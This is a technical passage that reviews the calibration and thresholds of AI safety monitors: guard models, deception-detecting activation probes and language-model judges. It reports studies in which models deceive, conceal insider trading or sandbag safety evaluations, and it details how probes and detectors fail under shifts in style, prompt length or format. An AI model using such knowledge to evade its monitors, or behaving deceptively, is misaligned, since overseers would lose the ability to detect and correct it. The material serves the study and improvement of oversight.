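where π₀ is the base rate in that dataset. The ratio in square brackets, called the likelihood ratio, is how many times more common the score is among harmful texts than among harmless ones. If the base rate changes to π₁ and nothing else changes, the likelihood ratio stays the same, so the corrected probability p satisfies

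p / (1 − p) = s / (1 − s) × (1 − π₀) / π₀ × π₁ / (1 − π₁).

For a score of 0.9, the original odds are 9. Balanced data make the middle factor 1, and a base rate of 1 in 1,000 makes the last factor 1/999. The new odds are 9/999, so the probability of harm is about 0.9%. A text needs a score of 0.999 before it is as likely to be harmful as harmless.

The correction multiplies all odds by the same number, so it keeps the order of the texts, but it depends heavily on extreme scores being accurate. Suppose a guard model gives a score of 0.999 to a group of texts, of which 90% are harmful in the balanced data. The error is only about 0.1, but at a base rate of 1 in 1,000, the corrected score would be 50% when the true probability is 0.9%. A team using the threshold of 0.048 from the earlier example would flag all these texts when it should flag none.

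### How reliable the scores are

Guard models' extreme scores are often wrong. In 2024, Liu and colleagues tested nine guard models on 12 public datasets. On one set of requests that they examined closely, most verdicts by Llama Guard, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard had a confidence of 90% to 100%. The best average expected calibration error (ECE) was 14.4% for requests and 11.4% for answers. These averages conceal large differences, as WildGuard's error was 4.4% on one set of requests and 33.8% on another. It was 34.9% on jailbreaks, requests that use tricks to get around a model's safety training. WildGuard's verdicts on the same jailbreaks were good, with an F1 score of 92.8%. (F1 combines sensitivity and precision into one number, their harmonic mean.)

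Newer guard models are better at ranking, but their confidence is still unreliable. Lek and colleagues compared 12 of them with their own model, LLaDA-Guard, which hides parts of a text and measures how well it can fill them in, once assuming the text is unsafe and once assuming it is safe. It uses the difference as its score instead of predicting a verdict word. The table shows average results for some of these models. AUPRC is roughly the average precision over all thresholds, so like AUROC it measures ranking, but it also depends on the base rate.

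| Guard model | AUPRC | F1 at a cut-off of 0.5 | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 94.1% | 82.8% | 0.138 |
| WildGuard 7B | 92.7% | 84.8% | 0.109 |
| LLaDA-Guard 8B | 92.7% | 84.9% | 0.088 |
| NemoGuard 8B | 90.6% | 83.2% | 0.126 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 87.3% | 78.1% | 0.095 |

Qwen3Guard ranks texts best but has the largest calibration error of the five classifiers. That error also affects its decisions. On ToxicChat, a set of real user requests, its AUPRC was 89.8% against LLaDA-Guard's 84.5%, but its F1 was 68.9% against 77.6%. Lek and colleagues ran Qwen3Guard in its strict mode, which may explain part of the difference.

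*Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) tested six general-purpose language models and four guard models on the same balanced items. The general-purpose models were all overconfident. To calibrate them, Hu had to divide the gap between their two logits by a factor that ranged from 2.7 to 9.0. A score of 0.999 would drop to 0.93 with the smallest factor and 0.68 with the largest. The guard models were better calibrated on average, but ShieldGemma missed half the harmful items.

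Low calibration error doesn't make a model a good moderator either. OLMo-2-7B had the lowest calibration error of the five models that Hu ranked, but it missed 54% of harmful items. Hu still finds it the best choice when at most 5% of content is harmful, because it raises few false alarms. This comparison leaves out the option of flagging nothing. If 1% of content is harmful and misses and false alarms count equally, OLMo gets 10% of items wrong, while flagging nothing gets 1% wrong. If misses are weighted heavily enough for OLMo to beat flagging nothing, the larger Qwen2.5-32B beats OLMo, so on Hu's figures OLMo is never the best option. These models all used their default cut-offs, which are poorly suited to rare harms.

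### Jev, calibrated overall but not on each benchmark

The company TypeSafe used reinforcement learning to train a model called Jev specifically to give calibrated probabilities. Jev answers questions about a text with probabilities and doesn't write text itself. In *Just Ask Jev*, Guo, Deng and colleagues (2026) tested it on 44 benchmarks for ten kinds of failure, including jailbreaks, deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). They mainly asked Jev a generic question, whether a response shows the failure, which they could use on 31 of the benchmarks.

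Jev ranks responses well. The median AUROC was 0.886 over the 31 benchmarks, and 0.905 over the 48 data files in a more detailed analysis. The ECE was 0.047 when the items from all 31 benchmarks were pooled, but the median for single benchmarks was 0.168. Small samples explain some of the higher error on single benchmarks, since observed frequencies vary by chance even when the probabilities are right. Guo and colleagues measured this effect by repeatedly drawing random outcomes from Jev's probabilities, which gave a median ECE of 0.074. On 24 of the 31 benchmarks, the actual error was larger than in 95% of these simulations.

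When benchmarks are pooled, calibration errors in opposite directions cancel. Suppose Jev gives a 0.3 probability of failure to 100 responses in each of two benchmarks, and 10 are failures in one and 50 in the other. Together, 60 of 200 are failures, or 30%, but Jev is off by 20 percentage points on each benchmark. Over the 48 files, Jev's average probability was 0.344 and the true share of failures was 0.362. Within a typical file, the two differed by 0.125. The largest gap was in social bias, where the average probability was 0.351 and 90% of the items were failures. A developer who wants to detect one particular failure needs Jev to be calibrated for that failure, and good calibration on the pooled data is weak evidence of that.

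Jev's error on each benchmark looks like a wrong base rate, but the same correction can't work for all benchmarks, because Jev's probabilities are too high on some and too low on others. Guo and colleagues tried a method that estimates the base rate from the scores, without labels. It assumes a base rate, corrects the scores, takes their average as the new base rate and repeats until the estimate settles. The median F1 at a cut-off of 0.5 fell from 0.706 to 0.690 or 0.571, depending on the starting assumption. Flagging every item would give a median F1 of 0.568.

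The method probably failed because it assumes that only the mix of failures and non-failures changes, while each group keeps the same distribution of scores. But sycophancy and prompt injection are different tests, and Jev may give clear failures 0.9 on one and 0.4 on the other. Suppose half the items in a benchmark are failures that score 0.4 and the rest score 0.1, so the ranking is perfect. The method starts from the correct base rate of 50% and takes the average score, 25%, as its new estimate. It then lowers the scores to match, so the next estimate is 11%, and the estimates keep falling towards zero.

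Using labels to choose the cut-off worked better. With 10 randomly selected labelled items per benchmark, Guo and colleagues raised the median F1 from 0.706 to 0.793. With 50 labels it was 0.803 on the benchmarks large enough to test this, and the best possible cut-offs would give 0.849. Most of the gain came from four benchmarks on which Jev ranked items very well but gave failures low scores. But on the eight benchmarks with the most trustworthy labels, fitting the cut-off on 10 items lowered F1 by 0.025.

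Ten labels would also be of little use for rare harms. If 1 in 1,000 items is harmful, there is a 99% chance that ten random items include no harmful ones. A new cut-off changes only which items Jev flags, so its probabilities remain as inaccurate as before.

Some of the apparent error may come from the benchmarks. One sycophancy benchmark labelled answers by whether they were correct. When Guo and colleagues gave Jev the true answers, its AUROC on these labels rose from 0.540 to 0.941, but its AUROC on labels for whether the model had moved towards the user's opinion fell from 0.712 to 0.288. Poor labels can't explain all of the error, because calibration was also worse than chance would explain on six of the eight benchmarks with trustworthy labels.

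Jev's confidence is still useful for deciding which items to send to a human. Median accuracy was 79% on all items and 93% on the half where Jev was most confident. The exception was again social bias, where Jev was wrong on every item in the tenth it was most confident about.

### One threshold or one for each setting

A company that uses the same guard model for a coding assistant, a companion app and a customer-service chatbot can apply one cut-off to all three or choose one for each. *Gate AI* (2026) describes a security filter with a single cut-off, chosen to flag at most 1% of harmless items across all its datasets combined. A single cut-off is easy to audit and doesn't require knowing where a request comes from, but it assumes that harmless items get similar scores everywhere. To check this, the developers also calculate the cut-off that would flag 1% of harmless items from each source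 separately, and look at how much these cut-offs vary.

*When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) found that the best cut-off for malicious-prompt classifiers ranged from 0.01 on some datasets to 0.73 on another. The common default of 0.5 is often a poor choice. On *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025), a test in Southeast Asian languages, ShieldGemma and Llama Guard 3 had their highest F1 at a cut-off of about 0.1.

False-positive rates also change between settings, even when ranking accuracy barely changes. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026) tested a detector on every pairing of 20 domains. Its AUROC was 0.952 within a domain and 0.943 across domains, but a cut-off that flagged 5% of harmless items in one domain flagged at least 26% in about one in 20 cross-domain tests. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) set a jailbreak detector to flag 5% of a curated set of harmless instructions.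 It flagged 12% to 27% of harmless requests from real users, depending on the language model it was protecting. Fitting a calibration curve beforehand doesn't prevent this. In *Prompt-Induced Score Variance in Zero-Shot Binary Vision-Language Safety Classification* (2026), calibrated image classifiers with a 5% target flagged 17% to 20% of harmless items on a different benchmark.

A very strict cut-off can still fail on new kinds of tasks. *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026) reports a filter for AI agents whose cut-off produced no false alarms on 192 harmless replies from each of two models. On new kinds of tasks, it flagged 8% of one model's harmless replies and 36% of the other's. For the first model, the number of real problems it caught fell from 11 of 19 to 1.

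A company can use separate cut-offs only if it knows which setting each request belongs to, the setting stays stable, and it has enough harmless examples from each. Tong and colleagues' method showed that a 1% target needs at least 299 examples per setting. Abbasi and colleagues tried to avoid the need for labels by choosing a cut-off that kept the overall share of flagged sessions constant in a new domain. This reduced one detector's false-positive rate from 50–72% to 22–31%. Another detector, which ranked sessions much less well in the new domains, caught only 12–27% of attacks at an attack rate of 2%. Tehabsim and colleagues found that resetting the cut-off on real user requests brought false positives closer to the target, but the detector then missed most attacks of some types, including types with a high AUROC.

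The share of alarms that are real can differ widely between settings with the same false-positive rate. In the example of a million requests, a 1% false-positive rate meant that 49% of alarms were real where 1 in 100 requests was harmful, and 0.9% where 1 in 10,000 was. If each kind of error is as bad in one setting as in the other, the company should flag requests at the same probability of harm in both. If the score was calibrated on balanced data, correcting for the base rate turns a probability threshold of 0.048 into a score cut-off of 0.83 in the first setting and 0.998 in the second.

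## Probes that read a model's internal activations

Running a guard model on every request is expensive because a second language model has to read everything the first one reads. A probe costs far less because it reuses activations, the numbers the chatbot's network computes as it processes a text. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks about as well as a prompted language model does, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. The findings informed the probes Google now runs on Gemini. Other researchers hope that probes can detect lies that leave no trace in the text.

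### From activations to a score

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. Each layer of the network represents each token as a list of numbers, often several thousand. A linear probe usually reads one layer. It scores a token by multiplying each number in the token's list by a weight, adding up the results and adding a constant. For example, if the list is (0.5, −1, 2), the weights are (1, 0.5, 1) and the constant is −1, the token's score is 0.5 − 0.5 + 2 − 1 = 1.

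To score a whole text of n tokens, many probes take the average:

s = (1/n) Σ (w · x_j + b),

where x_j is the activation of token j, w the list of weights and b the constant. If the text has two more tokens, with scores of 2 and 3, then s is 2. The logistic function σ turns this into 0.88. Researchers find the weights by logistic regression on labelled examples, such as honest and deceptive answers.

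A deception probe's output of 0.88 can be a probability only for data like the training set. Without any penalty on the weights, logistic regression sets its constant term so that the average output matches the share of positives in training, which is often one half. If deception is rarer in use than in training, the outputs are too high.

Even on familiar data, the scale of a probe's scores may mean little. When activations contain more numbers than there are training examples, some set of weights nearly always separates the examples perfectly. Scaling up those weights then always lowers the training loss, as with a reward model's score gaps. Researchers therefore add a penalty on large weights, called regularisation, and its strength largely determines how extreme the scores are. If a stronger penalty halves the weights and the constant, scores of 2 and 1 become 1 and 0.5, and the outputs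 fall from 0.88 and 0.73 to 0.73 and 0.62, but their order stays the same. In practice, a stronger penalty also changes the weights relative to one another, which can change the order of some items.

Averaging token scores also affects the scale. Suppose each token in a 100-token answer scores 0.4, which corresponds to a 60% chance of deception. Averaging gives the whole answer 60% as well. If the tokens were independent evidence, their scores would add up to 40 and deception would be practically certain. Real tokens provide heavily overlapping evidence, so the right figure is somewhere in between. Averaging and summing rank answers identically when they are the same length, but not necessarily otherwise.

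*What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) compared several ways of combining tokens in probes that predict whether a model's forecast will be correct. Probes that learn how heavily to weight each token separated correct from incorrect forecasts well but were persistently overconfident. Probes that used the covariance of the activations separated them equally well and were much better calibrated.

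Probe scores can also be too low. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025), the probes mostly rated the stakes of conversations lower than GPT-4o did, and the gap differed between datasets. *Calibrating LLM Judges* (2025) found that probes were generally better calibrated than the confidence models state in words, but underconfident on an easier benchmark.

### Apollo Research's deception probe

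The best-known deception probe comes from Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) at Apollo Research, in *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*. To train it, they fed simple factual statements to Llama 3.3 70B as if it had written them, each once with an instruction to pretend to be an honest person and once with an instruction to pretend to be a dishonest one. They left out the last five tokens of each statement so that the probe's output wouldn't depend on whether the finished statement was true. That output is therefore, before any adjustment, at best the probability that the model had received the dishonest instruction.

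Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues then tested the probe on answers in which the model deceived someone in a role-play, concealed insider trading or deliberately underperformed on a safety evaluation (sandbagging). The AUROC was between 0.96 and 0.999. With a cut-off set to flag 1% of ordinary chat answers, the probe caught 95% to 99% of the deceptive ones. They still considered this performance insufficient for a robust defence against deception.

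The probe's AUROC has held up better than the share of deceptive answers it catches. Cooney, Africa and Irving repeated the work at the UK's AI Security Institute in *Did you lie?* (2026) and found that the published code didn't set the cut-off the way the probe scores answers. The probe averages the token scores in each answer, but the code set the cut-off from individual token scores pooled across all the chat answers. When they set it from the averages instead, the share of deceptive role-play answers caught fell from 96% to 73.2%.

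Pooling tokens gives long answers more weight than short ones, which may explain the difference. Suppose 97 of 100 harmless answers have 200 tokens that all score 0, and the other three have five tokens that all score 2. The high-scoring tokens make up less than 0.1% of the total, so a cut-off meant to flag at most 1% of tokens could be just above 0. It would then flag 3% of the answers instead of the intended 1%. Correcting the cut-off doesn't change any answer's score, so the AUROC stays the same.

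### A shifted scale and a broken order

A probe can fail on new data in two ways. One is a shift in the whole scale. Suppose an unfamiliar writing style adds the same list of numbers c to every activation. The probe's score for a token becomes

w · (x + c) + b = (w · x + b) + w · c.

Every score moves by the same amount, w · c, so the answers keep their order, but a cut-off chosen on the old data is now in the wrong place. The order itself can also break, if the pattern that separated honest from deceptive answers in training no longer separates them. The table shows both failures for a cut-off of 1.5.

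| Data | Honest answers | Deceptive answers | AUROC | Deceptive answers caught | Honest answers flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | −3, −2, −1, 0 | 2, 3, 4, 5 | 1.00 | 4 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| All scores 3 lower | −6, −5, −4, −3 | −1, 0, 1, 2 | 1.00 | 1 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| All scores 3 higher | 0, 1, 2, 3 | 5, 6, 7, 8 | 1.00 | 4 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Order broken | −3, 0, 2, 4 | −2, −1, 1, 5 | 0.50 | 1 of 4 | 2 of 4 |

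A new cut-off would remove all the errors in the second and third rows. In the last row, a cut-off low enough to catch three deceptive answers also flags three honest ones. Pooling datasets can hide a shift. The first two rows together have an AUROC of 0.97, although the cut-off misses three of the four deceptive answers in the second row.

### Evidence of shifted scales

Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026), in *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, trained probes on 800 textbook-style medical statements to tell correct from incorrect ones. They then tested the probes on other statements rewritten as patient questions, clinical notes and casual messages. The average AUROC fell from 0.78 to 0.68, a moderate decline in how well the probes ranked the statements. But for one of the four language models, the best cut-off ranged from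 0.04 to 1.00 depending on the style. Some of this range may be due to chance, because each style had 200 statements.

Jailbreak detection offers cleaner evidence. Tehabsim and colleagues, whose jailbreak detector raised too many false alarms on real users' requests, saw the same with linear probes, which they trained on 800 harmless and 800 malicious prompts for each of four language models. With cut-offs that should have flagged 5% of harmless requests, the probes flagged 12% to 20% in one collection, ToxicChat. Cut-offs set on real requests came close to the 5% target, but the average share of attacks caught across 12 types fell:

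| Language model | Attacks caught, cut-off from curated prompts | Attacks caught, cut-off from real requests |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 95% | 71% |
| Llama 3 | 88% | 68% |
| Mistral | 77% | 51% |
| Vicuna | 77% | 40% |

So some of the apparent success at catching attacks came from flagging too many harmless requests. A small change in the cut-off can also greatly change the share of attacks caught. Another detector that reads Llama 2's activations had an AUROC of 0.94 on one type of attack. It caught 11% of these attacks when it flagged 5.4% of harmless requests, and all of them when it flagged 7.6%, because most of the attacks had nearly identical scores just below the first cut-off.

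Long prompts cause probes both to miss harmful text and to flag harmless text. Suppose 50 harmful tokens score 4 each and all other tokens score 0. The average score is 2 in a prompt of 100 tokens, but 0.0002 in a prompt of 900,000. A probe that takes the highest token score avoids this dilution, but a long harmless prompt is more likely to contain a high-scoring token by chance. If one harmless token in 100,000 exceeds the cut-off, a 100-token prompt has a 0.1% chance of a false alarm, while a 900,000-token prompt almost always causes one.

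Kramár and colleagues saw both problems when they applied cut-offs chosen on short prompts to prompts averaging over 900,000 tokens. The averaging linear probe missed 14% of short attacks and 99% of long ones. Two probes based on the highest scores missed no long attacks but flagged 44% and 82% of long harmless prompts. Kramár and colleagues report no AUROC, so it isn't clear how much a new cut-off for long prompts would have helped. The averaging probe flagged 0.5% of long harmless prompts and 0.9% of long attacks, so it may also have ranked the long prompts poorly.

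### Evidence of a broken order

A uniform shift in a probe's scores can't produce an AUROC near or below 0.5. In *Building Better Deception Probes Using Targeted Instruction Pairs*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained an Apollo-style probe on Gemma 2 9B, a much smaller model than the one Apollo used. The probe's AUROC was 0.374 on one part of MASK, a benchmark that pressures models to contradict facts they otherwise state correctly. This means it gave the honest answer a higher deception score than the deceptive one in about 63% of pairs. Reversing the scores would raise the AUROC to 0.626, but a developer would need labelled answers to know that the order was reversed.

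A small test on five open models with 1 to 9 billion parameters found the same weakness between Apollo's own three datasets. Probes trained on one dataset had a mean AUROC of 0.88 to 0.91 on unseen answers from the same dataset, and 0.468 on the other two. Probes trained on role-play scored 0.157 to 0.273 on sandbagging, so they usually rated honest answers as more deceptive than deceptive ones. The role-play answers are free dialogue and the sandbagging answers are multiple choice, so the probes may have relied on format. Llama 3.3 70B wrote all the answers, so the small models weren't producing the deception themselves.

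von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, identified some of what probes detect instead of lies. They had Llama 3.3 70B answer factual questions both as a normal assistant and as characters such as a flat-earther. An Apollo-style probe separated the true answers from the false ones with an AUROC of 0.862. However, it could have done so by recognising the instruction to play a character. When both answers followed that same instruction, the AUROC fell to 0.438.

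One likely cause is that probes fail to distinguish lying from disobedience, since developers train chatbots to be honest and a lie is therefore usually disobedient too. To test this, von Klinski and colleagues asked for an answer in square brackets, then supplied the right answer in round brackets and a wrong one in square brackets. The Apollo-style probe's AUROC was 0.170, meaning that it usually gave the correct but disobedient answer a higher deception score than the wrong but obedient one.

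A change in style alone can also disrupt how a probe ranks texts. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) tested probes on Gemma 3 models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. The probes had an AUROC of at least 0.998 on clean data, but their performance collapsed when the style of the text changed.

More complex detectors have a milder version of the problem. In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) worked with Anthropic researchers to fine-tune Gemma 3 models, rather than train linear probes, to detect whether an answer was a lie. The detectors' AUROC was about 0.95 on the types of lie they had trained on and 0.70 to 0.75 on others, so their ranking of answers was weaker on new types but still well above chance. Some of the remaining error may come from the labels, about a quarter of which changed when a stronger model reviewed them.

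Hopkins and colleagues chose AUROC because accuracy depends on a cut-off that may be badly placed. AUROC doesn't depend on a cut-off, so it measures order well, but their results can't show whether a cut-off would have kept working. Several of the other studies have the same limitation.

| Study | AUROC on familiar data | AUROC on new data | Tests cut-offs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natarajan and colleagues | At least 0.993 on nine of ten datasets | 0.374 on part of MASK | No |
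| Five small open models | 0.88–0.91 | 0.468 | No |
| von Klinski and colleagues, Apollo-style probe | 0.862 with different instructions | 0.438 with the same instruction | No |
| *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* | At least 0.998 | Collapse, no average given | No |
| Hopkins and colleagues | About 0.95 | 0.70–0.75 | No |
| Cooney and colleagues, Apollo-style probe | 0.91 | 0.75 | Yes |
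| Mishra and colleagues | 0.78 | 0.68 | Yes |
| Tehabsim and colleagues, linear probe | Not given | 0.88–0.95 | Yes |
| Kramár and colleagues | Not given | Not given | Yes |

Even with both kinds of measure, it can be hard to tell which failure occurred. Cooney and colleagues trained models to hide something they believed, such as the user's gender, and checked the models' written reasoning to confirm that they believed it. The researchers compared the Apollo-style probe with one that reads the activations as the model answers the question "did you lie?". Both had a median AUROC of 0.75 on these models. Balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, was 0.52 for the Apollo-style probe and 0.65 for the other.

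The Apollo-style probe's weaker ranking is enough to explain its balanced accuracy of 0.52, even without a shift in scores relative to the cut-off. If honest and deceptive scores follow bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.75 allows a balanced accuracy of at most 0.68. A cut-off that flags exactly 1% of honest answers catches only about 9% of the lies, which gives a balanced accuracy of 0.54.

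### Repairs for each failure

Developers can correct for a shifted scale by setting a new cut-off on recent harmless examples, as Tehabsim and colleagues did. This requires no examples of attacks, but getting usable probabilities requires labelled positives as well. Mishra and colleagues fitted a logistic curve to their probes' scores on about 100 labelled statements, which reduced the average expected calibration error from 0.341 to 0.135, still too high to read the scores as probabilities.

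Changing how a probe combines token scores can help it stay accurate on prompts longer than those it was trained on. Kramár and colleagues trained a probe on shorter prompts, averaged its scores over windows of ten tokens, and took the highest average. It missed 3% of long attacks and flagged 1.2% of long harmless prompts. Training a probe directly on long prompts gave similar results but cost 22 times as much. The window method solved only the problem of length. The probe still missed 42% of attacks that a language model had rewritten as stories. Sending the 8% of requests with the least certain scores to a language model reduced the overall error further.

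If a probe ranks answers in the wrong order, correcting it requires different weights, and therefore usually different training data. Von Klinski and colleagues added training questions that the model was instructed to answer incorrectly, so that giving a true answer meant disobeying. The new probe had an AUROC of 0.976 when both answers followed the same character instruction. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* reports that adding varied styles to the training data raised the average AUROC to about 0.98 on styles not used in training.

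More varied training data alone doesn't seem to be enough to repair a probe. Hopkins and colleagues combined several types of lie in training and saw no improvement on other types. When Cooney and colleagues trained the Apollo-style probe on more varied data, its median balanced accuracy on prompted lies fell from 0.84 to 0.81. The successful repairs broke a particular link between deception and something else, which requires knowing about the link. On Gemma 4, the "did you lie?" probe scored almost perfectly on all three of von Klinski and colleagues' tests for known confusions, yet its AUROC was 0.171 when both answers followed the same character instruction.

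Natarajan and colleagues instead trained separate probes for different kinds of deception, such as bluffing and concealment. A probe trained with instructions about lying under pressure raised the AUROC on the difficult part of MASK from 0.374 to 0.697. Across ten datasets, the best probe for each dataset beat the original probe by 0.108 on average. However, they chose these probes using results from the test data, so the gain is subject to the optimizer's curse. A developer who doesn't know what kind of deception to expect also can't make the same choice.

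Other researchers restrict a probe to a few directions in the activations that seem to carry over between datasets. *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (2026) found that probes worked better across datasets when they used directions based on how a model represents different characters instead of raw activations. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, a language model picked the directions by reading examples that activated them strongly or weakly. On insider trading, this closed 78% of the gap between an ordinary probe and the best achievable one, but on sandbagging it closed only 25%.

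Nobody has been able to test a repaired deception probe on the most important case, a highly capable model that lies strategically about its own goals, because, as Cooney and colleagues point out, there are no real examples yet. Developers can collect harmless conversations from such a model and use them to limit false alarms, but they can't use them to find out whether its lies would score higher than its honest answers.

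## Language models as judges of other models

Testing a probe, a guard model or a chatbot requires knowing which outputs were actually deceptive, harmful or wrong. People are too slow to label many thousands of transcripts, so researchers often use a language model as a judge. They report its verdicts as a rate, such as the share of conversations in which a chatbot encouraged a user's delusions. A judge can rank transcripts well and still get this rate badly wrong.

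### Bloom's headline rate

In December 2025 Anthropic released Bloom, an open-source tool that measures how often a model shows a particular behaviour. A researcher describes the behaviour, and language models then generate scenarios that might provoke it, simulate the user and any software tools, and score each transcript from 1 to 10 for how strongly the behaviour appears. The main measure, the elicitation rate, is the share of transcripts that score at least 7. When the behaviour was encouraging delusions, Anthropic reported rates of 88% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 2% for Kimi K2 Thinking.

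Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025) checked the judge in *Bloom* by scoring 40 transcripts by hand and comparing their scores with those of 11 models. Claude Opus 4.1, which judged the published results, had a Spearman correlation of 0.86 with the human scores, compared with 0.75 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 0.47 for GPT-5 and 0.23 for GPT-OSS-120B. The two Claude models probably did best partly because the researchers had refined the judge's instructions by studying those models' mistakes.

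A rank correlation can't show how many transcripts should score at least 7. Suppose people give ten transcripts scores of 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7 and 9, and a judge scores each one a point higher. The rank correlation is 1, but the elicitation rate (the share of transcripts scoring at least 7) is 20% with the human scores and 30% with the judge's.

Gupta and colleagues also grouped the scores into low (1–3), medium (4–6) and high (7–10). The judge and the humans agreed most consistently on low and high transcripts. This comparison is more relevant than the correlation, because the elicitation rate depends on the boundary between medium and high. The researchers found no pattern in the few major disagreements, where one side chose low and the other high. But a judge that regularly gave a 7 where people gave a 6 would raise the rate without causing any major disagreements.

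Forty transcripts are also too few to measure rare errors. If a judge made no mistakes on 20 harmless transcripts, its false-positive rate could still be as high as 14%, with 95% confidence. Claude Opus 4.5's published rate of 0.00 on two of the four behaviours is more reassuring, because a judge that often raised false alarms on that model's transcripts couldn't have produced it. The judge may still raise more false alarms on other models' transcripts.

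Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows the true rates, so they instructed Claude models to show one of ten quirks, such as flattery, and checked whether Bloom gave them higher rates than the same models without the instruction. It did for nine quirks. For the tenth, self-promotion, the ordinary model promoted itself in the transcripts about as often as the instructed one. This is good evidence that Bloom detects large differences between models, but it doesn't show that a model given a rate of 40% misbehaves in 40% of the scenarios.

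The rates also change with the number of example transcripts, the length of the conversations and how much the evaluating model reasons. Anthropic says the ranking of models stays largely the same. Gupta and colleagues measured this for four Claude models with Kendall's W, which is 1 if the rankings are identical and 0 if there is no agreement between them. It was 0.66 when they varied the examples, 0.63 when they varied conversation length and 0.38 when they varied reasoning. Sonnet 4.5 showed the least bias towards itself in nearly every configuration, but the order of the other three models was much less stable.

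### How a judge's errors change a rate

Let θ be the true share of transcripts that show the behaviour. The judge flags some of these correctly, which adds θ × sensitivity to its rate. It also wrongly flags some of the others, which adds (1 − θ) × (1 − specificity). Therefore

judged rate = θ · sensitivity + (1 − θ) · (1 − specificity).

Suppose two chatbots show a behaviour in 70% and 74% of scenarios, and the judge has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7. The judged rates are

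0.70 × 0.9 + 0.30 × 0.3 = 0.72
0.74 × 0.9 + 0.26 × 0.3 = 0.744.

The order is correct, but the gap has shrunk from 4 percentage points to 2.4. Collecting the terms that contain θ shows why:

judged rate = J · θ + (1 − specificity), where J = sensitivity + specificity − 1.

J, or Youden's index, is 0.6 here, so the judged gap between any two models is 60% of the true gap. As long as J is positive and the same for every model, the judged rate increases with the true rate, and a large enough sample will rank the models correctly.

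The judged rates in this example are close to the true ones only because the two kinds of error nearly cancel. They cancel exactly at a true rate of 75%. A chatbot with a true rate of 10% would get a judged rate of 36%. As with guard models, most alarms are false when the behaviour is rare. If one chatbot has a true rate of 0.1% and another 0.2%, their judged rates would be 30.06% and 30.12%. A developer would need about 4.5 million transcripts from each chatbot for the difference between these judged rates to exceed the usual 95% margin of error.

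The order itself is at risk if the judge's errors differ between models. Suppose the judge has a sensitivity of 0.85 and a specificity of 0.8 on the second chatbot, perhaps because its style is different. That chatbot's judged rate becomes

0.74 × 0.85 + 0.26 × 0.2 = 0.681,

which is below the first chatbot's 0.72. The judge is better on the second chatbot by Youden's index, 0.65 against 0.6, yet the comparison now points the wrong way, and judging more transcripts would only make the wrong answer look more certain.

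### Correcting a rate with labelled items

Solving the formula for θ gives a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests:

θ = (judged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) recommends this correction for language-model judges, with sensitivity and specificity estimated from human-labelled items. It also gives a confidence interval that includes the uncertainty from those labels.

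Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested the correction on MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions with known answers. The judge saw a model's reasoning without the final answer and decided whether it led to the right one. On mathematics questions, Mistral Large accepted 82.2% of the reasoning by Qwen 2.5 7B. On a separate labelled third of the questions, it had a sensitivity of 0.947 and a specificity of 0.569. The correction is

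(0.822 + 0.569 − 1) / (0.947 + 0.569 − 1) = 0.391 / 0.516 ≈ 0.76.

Qwen's true accuracy was 73.5%, so the correction removed most of the error. Fiedler's 95% interval for the corrected figure was 67.8% to 82.5%. The interval for the uncorrected rate was much narrower, from 79.8% to 84.5%, but excluded the true value.

The correction divides by J, which magnifies chance errors in the judged rate. An error of 1 percentage point becomes about 2 when J is 0.5 and 10 when J is 0.1. Lee and colleagues estimated how often people on the website Chatbot Arena preferred each of six models, using GPT-4.1-mini as the judge and a tenth of the human votes as labels. Their intervals contained the true value at least 95% of the time but were 18 to 27 percentage points wide.

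Prediction-powered inference uses the labels differently. It starts with the rate that people found in the labelled sample, then adjusts it for the difference in the judge's rate between the unlabelled and labelled items:

θ = human rate on labelled items + λ · (judged rate on unlabelled items − judged rate on labelled items).

In the basic version, λ is 1. A refinement called PPI++ sets λ to the value that gives the estimate the lowest variance. As J approaches zero, λ does too, and the estimate comes to depend only on the human labels. Fiedler found PPI++ the most consistently reliable of the methods tested.

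The two corrections can disagree when the labelled items are old. Suppose people labelled 200 transcripts last month and found the behaviour in 140 of them. The judge flagged 126 of these 140 and 18 of the other 60, or 72% of the total. This month it flags 74.4% of a large new batch. The Rogan-Gladen correction gives an estimate of 74% for the new batch. The basic form of prediction-powered inference gives 0.70 + (0.744 − 0.72), or 72.4%, and PPI++, with a λ of about 0.63, gives 71.5%.

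If the judge's sensitivity and specificity haven't changed, 74% is the correct estimate. Lee and colleagues show that only the Rogan-Gladen correction stays unbiased when the true rate shifts in this way. The other two methods treat last month's rate as partly valid for this month. If people instead label a random sample of this month's transcripts, this problem disappears and PPI++ is usually more precise.

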